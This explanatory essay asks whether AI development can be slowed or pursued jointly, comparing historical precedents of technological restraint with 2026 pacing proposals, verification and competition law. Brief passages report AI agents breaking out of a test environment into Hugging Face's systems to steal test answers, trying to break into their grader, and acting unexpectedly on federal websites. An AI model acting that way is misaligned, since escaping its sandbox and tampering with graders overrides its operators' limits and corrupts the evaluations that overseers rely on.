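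Nuclear weapons spread to fewer countries than many people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. By January 2026 only nine did, with an estimated 12,187 warheads, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments. The researcher Matthijs Maas writes in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they had started or considered. Some of these countries could rely instead on a promise from the United States to defend them. A bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large plants to produce, so inspectors knew what to look for.

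Even so, nine rival arsenals are the kind of outcome the argument about AI predicts. If three-quarters of the actors able to build advanced AI held back, the rest would still be competing. The limits on nuclear weapons are also getting weaker. SIPRI reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May was the third in a row to end without an agreed document.

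### A secret program under a treaty

President Nixon ended the American germ weapons program in November 1969, the decision Joy later held up as a model. At the time, Nixon was under pressure over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in effect from 1975, banned such weapons for every country that joined.

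The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention while secretly expanding its own biological weapons program. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates the decision to expand to the end of 1971, a few months before the signing. The program grew to 40 to 50 facilities plus a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea. If the leadership had expected a major war, these plants could have started producing thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year.

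Britain's draft of the treaty included on-site inspections, but the American and Soviet negotiators took them out. Western governments instead got their proof from the director of a Soviet laboratory, who defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close the program. Gorbachev knew about the program but repeatedly denied that it existed. Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, seventeen years after the treaty took effect.

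The Soviet biological weapons program suggests that countries sometimes cheat to get things they do not badly need. The Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons, and Leitenberg notes that its germ weapons could not reach the United States, apart from Alaska. The documents that would explain the decision are still secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) suggests that part of the reason was the poor state of Soviet biology, which led scientists who wanted to bring genetic engineering to the country to "play the military card". If so, the scientists' curiosity and the army's fear reinforced each other.

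In 1974, leading Western biologists publicly called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and at the Asilomar conference in February 1975 they agreed on safety rules for resuming them. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* points out that the Soviets had by then launched Ferment, a weapons program that used the same techniques, but the scientists at Asilomar had no way of knowing about it.

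### CFCs, nuclear tests and edited babies

The Montreal Protocol is probably the best example of a worldwide agreement to stop making something profitable. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the protocol in 1987. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified it, and production of CFCs for most uses has ended.

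However, phasing out CFCs was unusually cheap. A small number of chemical companies made most of them, and the largest, DuPont, could hope to sell the replacements. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion, even if no other country made them. By those estimates, the United States had reason to stop whatever other countries did, which is the reverse of the argument's third premise. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, and members later set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the switch.

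Cheating is easy to detect too, because anyone can sample the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, when there should have been almost no new production. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

Outsiders can also detect nuclear tests, which shake the ground and can leak radioactive gas. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 would forbid all of them. It has never come into force because 44 listed countries must all ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. Yet most of the world has observed an informal ban, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. North Korea is the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in 2017.

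Vedomosti's *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США* (2026) reports that a Russian envoy said in November that Russia was keeping to its nuclear testing moratorium but would respond if the United States resumed testing. This resembles the conditional restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

Suspicion that other countries are testing nuclear weapons could undo the test ban. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" because other countries were testing. Russia and China deny his accusation (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). Trump's energy secretary quickly said that no nuclear explosions were planned, and none had followed by September 2026. A country might be able to muffle a small test by conducting it in a large underground cavity. The United States has blown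 up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to detect such tests, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026).

The leading powers also lost less by giving up nuclear tests than a newcomer would have. The United States had already carried out more than a thousand and could use the results in computer simulations.

No worldwide treaty forbids cloning a person or making genetic changes that future generations would inherit, yet scientists almost everywhere avoid both. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human in the thirty years since Dolly the sheep. Françoise Baylis and colleagues reviewed the laws and guidelines on heritable gene editing in 2020 and found that 75 countries prohibited it and none expressly allowed it.

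The known exception is He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in November 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twin girls when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China punished him even though it might have gained from leading the field. But he had revealed the experiment himself, and a scientist less interested in fame could have kept it secret.

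There was also little to gain from editing embryos or cloning people. Doctors could already stop a father with HIV from infecting his child, and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested instead. Cloning is still very unreliable. When Chinese scientists cloned macaque monkeys in 2018, they implanted 79 embryos to get two healthy babies. If editing became safe and could prevent heart disease or raise intelligence, many more people would want it. An American startup, Preventive, raised about $30 million in 2025 to study whether embryo editing can be made safe, so the taboo may soon be harder to maintain.

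### Joint projects

People who propose a joint AI project often take CERN as their model. Twelve European countries founded the physics laboratory in 1954, when none of them could easily afford accelerators like those in the United States. Nobody was going to sell CERN's discoveries, so its members lost little by publishing everything. Even under these conditions, the project united only Europe. The United States kept building its own accelerators, and the two sides raced to find the Higgs boson, whose discovery CERN announced in 2012.

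ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, is closer to a global effort. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, and they have kept working together despite the war in Ukraine. It is also very slow, and in 2024 its managers said it would not start running on its full fuel mixture until 2039. The members never promised to stop other fusion work, and private companies had raised nearly $10 billion by 2025 in the hope of selling fusion power sooner.

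The Human Genome Project resembles AI more closely, because somebody could make money from the result. It started in 1990, and public laboratories in six countries eventually shared the work and put new data online within a day. In 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter founded Celera, a company that promised to sequence the genome in three years. Celera planned to sell access to its own database, and it could use the public project's data for free.

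The public laboratories responded by speeding up and aiming first for a rough draft with gaps in it. Both sides announced their drafts at the White House in June 2000, and the public project finished in 2003, two years ahead of its original schedule. Competition probably helped, since researchers got the genome sooner and filled the gaps later. But within months of one company seeing a way to profit, a joint project that had lasted eight years was in a race and had begun to put speed ahead of completeness. Rushing a rough draft of the genome was also much safer than rushing advanced AI would be.

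### Is restraint common?

Some researchers think restraint happens much more often than people assume. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and much medical research. Grace says American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against the bacterium strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing 500,000 people a year.

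Grace also thinks economic pressure is weaker than it looks, even when nobody objects to a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to develop penicillin as a drug until 1939, while hundreds of thousands of Americans died of bacterial illnesses every year. This delay is a good reason to doubt that useful technologies always arrive quickly. It is less relevant to AI because thousands of well-paid people are already trying to improve AI.

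Maas gives stranger examples of abandoned technologies. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon for scattering radioactive material. Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The Soviet government canceled OGAS, an early version of the internet. Maas argues that we undercount such cases because unbuilt technologies leave few traces, while new weapons and broken treaties are memorable. When we hear of an abandoned project, we tend to assume it would never have worked. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more study.

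He also concedes that the reasons varied. Some projects ended because they looked too expensive or duplicated something else, and others because of infighting. Concern about risk, treaties or public opinion decided only a few. Those few matter most for AI, because a project that ended because of its cost is little evidence of whether governments would give up something they wanted.

Skeptics can reply that people gave up technologies that were worth little to them. This fits most of the cases. Nixon gave up germ weapons but kept his nuclear ones, and refrigerators work without CFCs. A strep vaccine is an exception, because it would clearly have been worth a great deal to somebody. The reply can also easily become circular. If the only evidence that a technology was worth little is that somebody gave it up, no case could count against the reply.

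Patients would have gained from the vaccine, but the regulators who blocked the trials lost little by waiting. Governments can hold back their own companies in this way without asking other countries, as long as the delay does not strengthen a rival. Delaying a vaccine does not leave a country at another's mercy, but officials in Washington and Beijing have reason to fear that delaying AI would.

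Grace argues that a kind of AI that would probably destroy the world is worthless even to its builder, so giving it up is no sacrifice. She compares it to other machines that nobody builds because nobody would want them. Her argument is right, but builders will hold back for this reason only if they believe the AI is that dangerous, and they disagree widely about the risk.

### How AI compares

| Technology | Value to the holder | Able actors | Detecting cheating | Substitutes | Result |
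|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1946 | Very high | One, soon two | Hard in a closed country | None | No agreement |
| Nuclear weapons after 1968 | Very high | Dozens of countries | Usually possible | An ally's protection | Nine nuclear states |
| Biological weapons | Low for a nuclear power | Many countries | Very hard | Nuclear weapons | Treaty, with a huge secret program |
| CFCs | Moderate | Few large companies | Easy | Other chemicals | Almost gone |
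| Nuclear tests | Lower after many tests | Nine states | Easy, except for small ones | Simulations | Informal ban, mostly kept |
| Human cloning and heritable editing | Low so far | Many laboratories | Hard | Embryo testing | One known violator |
| CERN | Scientific | Few countries | Easy | National accelerators | Joint, with American rivals |
| ITER | High but distant | Few countries | Easy | Smaller reactors | Joint, with private rivals |
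| Human Genome Project | Scientific and commercial | Few laboratories | Hard | None | Joint, with one private rival |
| Advanced AI | Very high, with profits along the way | About a dozen companies | Easy for large data centers, hard for what they train | Current models and specialized AI, for some uses | Undecided |

Of the earlier technologies, nuclear weapons come closest to AI in value, but AI also makes money. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons add little once a country can strike back after any attack, while AI has no obvious point at which further advances stop helping. They add that everyone could see what the bomb did to Hiroshima, whereas the dangers of AI accidents are "more subtle, theory dependent, or fantastic seeming". Because companies lead the work on AI, governments would have to restrain them as well as their own laboratories.

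Maas, who wants people to take restraint seriously, says AI lacks many of the conditions that made restraint possible in the past. Abandoned technologies often took a long time to develop without making a profit along the way, belonged to a single institution, or disgusted the public. Public opinion is the most likely of these conditions to change, since American voters backed limits on data centers in November 2026.

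The small number of actors able to develop advanced AI is more encouraging. There are about as many as there are nuclear states, and nearly all of these actors depend on the same few chip suppliers, much as a bomb program depends on enriched uranium. The closest precedent for pacing AI development may be the ban on nuclear tests, which limits how far countries can improve a weapon they already have without requiring them to give it up. Similarly, AI companies that slowed down together could keep selling their current models. The important difference is that companies can earn billions of dollars by developing better AI, an incentive that nuclear testing never offered.

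These cases cannot give a reliable probability that AI developers will hold back. Restraint mostly held in three of the six cases where governments or scientists tried to limit a technology. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a few observations, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases, which gives (3 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 50%. Two of the cases, the atomic bomb in 1946 and nuclear weapons after 1968, involved technologies of very high value. Neither was a complete success, so counting only those two gives (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 25%.

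So the choice of cases alone can halve the estimate, and people choose cases partly because they already know the outcomes. The cases are also not independent, since three of the six concern nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch Plan as a single observation that one large shock might have changed, and advise readers to study how people made decisions more than how the plan turned out.

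These cases show that the world sometimes holds back, which refutes the argument that competing development of AI is inevitable because the world never does. They still give some support to the weaker forecast that competing development is likely, because in none of them did every capable actor give up something as valuable to it as AI is to its developers.

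## Attempts to slow AI development or pursue it jointly

A concerted effort to slow AI, or to build it together, would need all the actors able to build advanced AI to take part and to accept limits that stop them from doing something they want to do. Someone would have to be able to check that they kept to the limits, and anyone caught breaking them would have to lose more than they gained.

By early December 2026, no attempt had all four. But people who run the leading companies were arguing publicly about where the limits should be, and OpenAI and Anthropic had each held back some of their own work.

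### Pledges before 2026

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to help a careful rival that came close to building AGI, and suggested that "close" might mean a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI has continued to compete with all its rivals.

An open letter organized by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, which Elon Musk signed, asked every AI laboratory to pause for at least six months. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable. It called on governments to impose the pause if the companies didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading developer paused.

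Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models were then so weak that studying their dangers was, in his view, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This argument is fair for safety research but weaker for institutions, because governments could have used those months to work out how to inspect a data center, work the industry was still asking them to start in 2026.

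In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They acknowledged that AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but agreed to no limits. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. The promise was a limit on paper, but each company set its own thresholds and could change them.

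### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy went further than most by committing the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its rivals were doing. Anthropic dropped its commitments to unilateral pauses in February 2026. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

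The race models would lead one to expect this. A promise to stop unilaterally is easy to make while the danger is distant, but it becomes harder to keep as the danger gets closer, which is when the promise starts to matter.

In June 2026, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments jointly slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, according to Quartz (2026). They wrote that having this ability would "likely be a good thing", To Vima reports. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) says a slowdown would require Anthropic's peers around the world to agree and someone to set up enforcement.

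The post appeared days after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public. Bloomberg notes that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. But asking for the product to arrive later would be a strange way to advertise it to investors.

### From a request to a plan

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them eventually signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind.

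A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the signers still did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

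John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, gave the best reason to sign such a cautious statement. He said it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Such common knowledge can be enough to help in a stag hunt. Zhao warned that pacing works only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

Amodei proposed a plan on September 12, with three steps:

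1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may improve without checks.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Anthropic could take the first step alone and committed to it immediately. In October, it gave this kind of access to six employees of the evaluator METR. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

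Altman and Musk both responded favorably, according to Karpf, though this did not commit them to a particular speed. Altman also told the UN Security Council that month that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Hassabis had already said in January that he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. That condition is much harder to meet than anything in Amodei's first two steps, which leave out China.

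### What governments agreed to

The American government showed in the summer of 2026 that it could restrain AI companies. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Unlike pledges, these restrictions had legal force. But they applied to releases, and a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

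When President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, he agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, and the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he said.

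On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala).

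In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. This extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The new agreement limits military use of AI but does not restrict how capable AI becomes.

Modest measures such as a hotline have led to larger agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their own hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. But they had already been negotiating over tests for years, and there is no sign yet that American and Chinese officials are negotiating a limit on AI development.

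### A limit that companies could measure

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They still wanted development to continue, and in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

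They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea Pachocki had put forward the week before. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next word of a text by giving each possible word a probability. If *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, the model's loss is the average of −ln(*p*). Its perplexity, which is lower for better models, is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, the same as guessing among eight equally likely words.

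The measure is useful because it is a single number and researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be before they finish training it. Under Pachocki's plan, each company would adopt the same limits and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

On December 4, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that perplexity is a poor basis for a limit. He said that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success.

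DeepSeek's work on its R1 model supports him. In its 2025 paper, the company reported that reinforcement learning alone raised an experimental model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. Under a limit on pretraining loss, the model would have counted as equally capable before and after this training. Encouraging companies to rely more on reinforcement learning could also be dangerous, because a model rewarded for results may learn to cheat. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to break into the program that graded them.

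The two companies disagree here about how to measure the limits, which is much easier to resolve than a disagreement about whether to have them. The gaps in OpenAI's proposal are harder to resolve. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

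Here is how the main attempts compare on the four requirements:

| Attempt | Who takes part | Limit on development | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | OpenAI | Stop competing with a careful rival near success | OpenAI | None |
| Pause letter, 2023 | No leading developer | Six months without training beyond GPT-4 | Nobody | None |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | Nobody | None |
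| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Set by each company | Mostly the companies | Bad publicity |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies | None on speed | Outside auditors | None in law |
| US–China agreements, 2026 | Two governments | None | Nobody | None |
| OpenAI's proposed limits, 2026 | Any company that agrees | Not yet set | Not named | Not named |

### Did anyone slow down?

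OpenAI paused training of its latest models twice in three months. The first pause followed the Hugging Face attack in July. The second came on September 25, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites. Condon reports that OpenAI promised to resume only with additional safeguards and expected to pause again. The company later said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It still had plenty to work with during the pause, and a month later it released its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

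Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30, moving the pretraining of its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. If a company built four such models a year, the 14-day waits would total 56 days, about 15% of the year, but the slowdown would be smaller because its researchers and older models would keep working.

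These delays are real sacrifices, and they count against the view that no company will slow down unless its rivals do, but they are short. Anthropic's six-week delay is less than half of the 93 days by which the leading open-weight model trailed the frontier in early December, so Anthropic could wait that long without falling behind Moonshot, though OpenAI and Google are closer competitors.

The field as a whole did not slow noticeably either. On November 20, METR researchers reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that models were still quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires. According to the report's full title, these abilities are also getting harder to measure, which makes it harder to write a limit in terms of test scores.

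### Checking what happens inside a data center

Inspectors could monitor AI chips fairly well. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden training run. If inspectors can tell what a chip has been used for, checking 300 at random gives them about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used for the run (1 − 0.99^300). This method fails for undeclared chips, so inspectors would also have to track chips from the factory.

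Finding out what a chip has been used for is harder. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The developer would hand over a log of the whole run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to check the log. Engineers would have to build such a system and secure it against a government that wanted to cheat.

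Even with an honest log, people can disagree about which work the agreement forbids. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but that would also limit safety research. So they exempt some narrow safety and product work, and would otherwise rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. They expect companies to relabel their projects to escape the limit. For example, a project to make a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its sales, so a company could present it as safety work.

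Better methods are even harder to control. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and a good idea can be written down in a notebook. If the computing needed for a given result falls sixfold a year, then after two years a training run at a fixed size limit can achieve what would originally have taken 36 times as much computing.

Limits on computing would still slow the search for those ideas, because researchers need computing power to test them. But an agreement would have to cut that power sharply to slow AI much. In Tadepalli's rough model of AI research, halving the computing power for experiments would slow progress by about 27%, and cutting it by 90% would slow progress by about 65%.

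### Competition law

An agreement between rivals to hold back a product looks a lot like a cartel, even if it is meant to benefit the public. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. According to Le Recul's *Anthropic veut ralentir l'IA* (2026), he asked the American government for an exemption from competition law.

American courts have been unsympathetic to the argument that competition is unsafe. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that kept engineers from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court replied that the law does not let an industry decide that competition itself is bad. There is also good reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to slow a technology. In 1969, the government accused American carmakers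 of conspiring to delay devices that would reduce pollution, and the companies settled.

Antitrust law is a smaller obstacle than the others because Congress can remove it by imposing limits on every company, which would make an agreement between them unnecessary. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives the participants a defense against antitrust suits. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would adopt the same limits individually, which may be easier to defend than a contract.

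### Distrust and the developers left out

If American companies agreed among themselves to slow down, they would still have to worry about competition from China. Epoch AI puts the average American lead at seven months. If American companies with that lead halved their speed while Chinese developers continued at full speed, the Chinese would catch up in 14 months, or later if they relied on distilling American models.

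Amodei says that pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". This argument may help persuade Washington, but it gives Chinese officials little reason to join. He also wants the United States to maintain export controls while it negotiates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports this policy and thinks America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

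US export controls make it harder to design a penalty for cheating on an agreement. The obvious penalty is to stop selling the offending country advanced chips, but the United States already refuses to sell China the best ones. It could offer to relax the ban in return for inspections and restore it if China cheated, though supporters of the controls are unlikely to trust China with the chips first.

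Companies also distrust each other. Each can point to a promise that another has changed, and Anthropic's decision in February is one of the clearest examples. Anthropic's new embedded evaluators may reduce this distrust more than any statement could, because rivals have some reason to believe METR.

### Who gains from a slowdown

Karpf's objection to letting AI companies regulate themselves is stronger if the limits protect the leading companies, which depends on what they limit. Under a cap on model capability, followers catch up while the leaders wait. But if the limit is on how fast every company may improve, a company that is four months behind stays at least four months behind. Amodei's "speed limits" could therefore suit Anthropic better than OpenAI's thresholds would, though he proposes them to keep AI from improving itself without human control.

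The rules also impose fixed costs. A company with Anthropic's revenue can easily afford outside evaluators and a large safety staff, but a startup may not be able to. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by applying the rules only to developers near the frontier.

A slowdown might even benefit AI companies financially. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. If rivals all spent less on training, they could keep more of what they earn. This financial interest is a good reason for somebody other than the companies to write the rules, though it doesn't make the danger less real.

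### One project, or many under inspection

The most ambitious proposals would replace the competitors with a joint project. In 2017 the psychologist Gary Marcus suggested an international AI laboratory modeled on CERN, and Hassabis has backed a "CERN for AGI". The phrase can mean two very different things. One is a public laboratory that works alongside the companies, which would add another competitor if it reached the frontier. A laboratory of CERN's size would have trouble getting there, because CERN costs its members roughly $1.5 billion a year, while five American companies were expected to spend more than 500 times that on capital projects in 2026.

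The other idea is to give a single international body a monopoly on developing advanced AI and ban such work everywhere else, as Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023). This would end the race if every capable country enforced the ban. It would need all the verification that a slowdown needs, and the countries would also have to agree on how to run the project and share what it produced.

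A joint project would also give whoever controlled it enormous power. Altman and Brockman argue that commercial competition helps prevent such a concentration of power. They have an interest in saying so, but critics of their company also worry about concentrated power. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, illustrates this concern. Even in the more hopeful of its two endings, the American government combines the leading companies' computing power, and a small committee of officials and executives ends up in control of superintelligence.

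In 1946, American planners wanted to spread atomic plants across several countries. A joint AI project could similarly divide the key to an encrypted model among its members, so that the model would run only with the consent of several of them. But the model has to run on chips somewhere, and the country that hosts them could seize them by force.

A verified slowdown avoids some of this by leaving the existing developers in place. The AI Futures Project proposed one in 2026. A draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025 shows how strict the rules might have to be. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about five years to reach the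 limit, so smaller clusters are fairly safe to ignore.

Sixteen such chips cost about half a million dollars, which many university departments and small companies can afford, so inspectors would have to monitor thousands of organizations that have no plans to build superintelligence. Better algorithms would soon make that threshold too high, so the draft would also restrict some AI research, and governments would have to decide which ideas their scientists may work on. The draft would spread control over AI more widely than a single project would, but it would also give the inspectors a good deal of power.

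## Whether the outcome is a default or a choice

Separate development by many actors is the default outcome in the sense that it will probably continue unless the parties collectively decide otherwise. Every plan to slow AI, or to build it jointly, requires such a decision.

A default can be avoidable, and even unlikely. In 1985 the default was that companies would keep making CFCs and the ozone layer would keep thinning, but two years later governments decided otherwise. Some people may also intend a default. A few people want machines to replace us, and a race might bring that about without any collective decision. Collective decisions can have unintended results too. Americans adopted Prohibition by amending their constitution, and it enriched gangsters, which few of its supporters intended.

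A traffic jam is a simple example. Suppose 2,400 drivers arrive over an hour at a bridge that can carry 1,800 cars an hour. The last driver waits 20 minutes. Nobody chose the jam, which resulted from each driver's choice to drive. If one of them had stayed home, each driver behind would have waited two seconds less.

The excuse that nobody chose a traffic jam gets weaker once somebody can end it. In 2006 Stockholm began charging drivers to enter or leave the city center at busy times, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. A city council that knows this and does nothing has chosen to put up with jams it didn't cause.

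Suppose instead that the vehicles are all trucks and belong to three companies, whose chief executives know one another. Each executive can truthfully say that keeping her own trucks at home would not clear the bridge. But the three of them could agree by phone to clear it, which 2,400 strangers could not do. Frontier AI is somewhere between the two cases. Three companies lead, and the people who run them know each other, but perhaps ten more developers are close enough behind to continue if those three stopped.

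### Technological determinism

Technological determinists think such outcomes are hardly up to anybody, because technology follows its own course. Allan Dafoe, who cowrote the study of the Baruch Plan, complained in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that scholars mostly use the term to dismiss people they disagree with. He wanted to rescue what was true in the idea. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he described four versions of it:

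- **Technological politics.** People build their political aims into physical things. Paris got long, straight boulevards partly so that cavalry could reach riots quickly.
- **Technological momentum.** A system becomes hard to change once people have sunk money into it, as Americans did when they spread their cities out for cars.
- **Unintended consequences.** Inventions arrive faster than people can understand their effects, so events push societies around.
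- **Military and economic competition.** Groups that adopt a useful technology outcompete groups that refuse it.

The last theory is Dafoe's own, and it bears most directly on AI. When one group adopts a technology and becomes richer or stronger, its rivals have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Eventually nearly everyone has the technology, even if most of them would have preferred a world without it. Others had argued that technology only opens a door, and Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

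His main example is Japan. In the seventeenth century its rulers brought gunmakers under central control and, by his account, paid them not to make guns until the skill was lost. This exaggerates, since the historian David Howell has shown that villagers kept many guns to protect their crops from animals. Still, Japan fell far behind in military technology. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demanded trade and promised to return with more ships. Within 15 years the regime had fallen, and its successors set out to learn everything they could about Western industry.

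The mechanism works only if the technology gives its users a real advantage, at least one group uses it, and the pressure reaches everyone else. Japan could neglect guns for about 200 years because it was an island and the pressure took that long to arrive. The theory also works better over centuries than over decades. Dafoe observes that scholars who study individual decisions usually conclude that people steer technology, while those who study long stretches of history conclude the opposite. He thinks both can be right at their own scale, just as wind explains ripples on the sea and the moon explains the tides.

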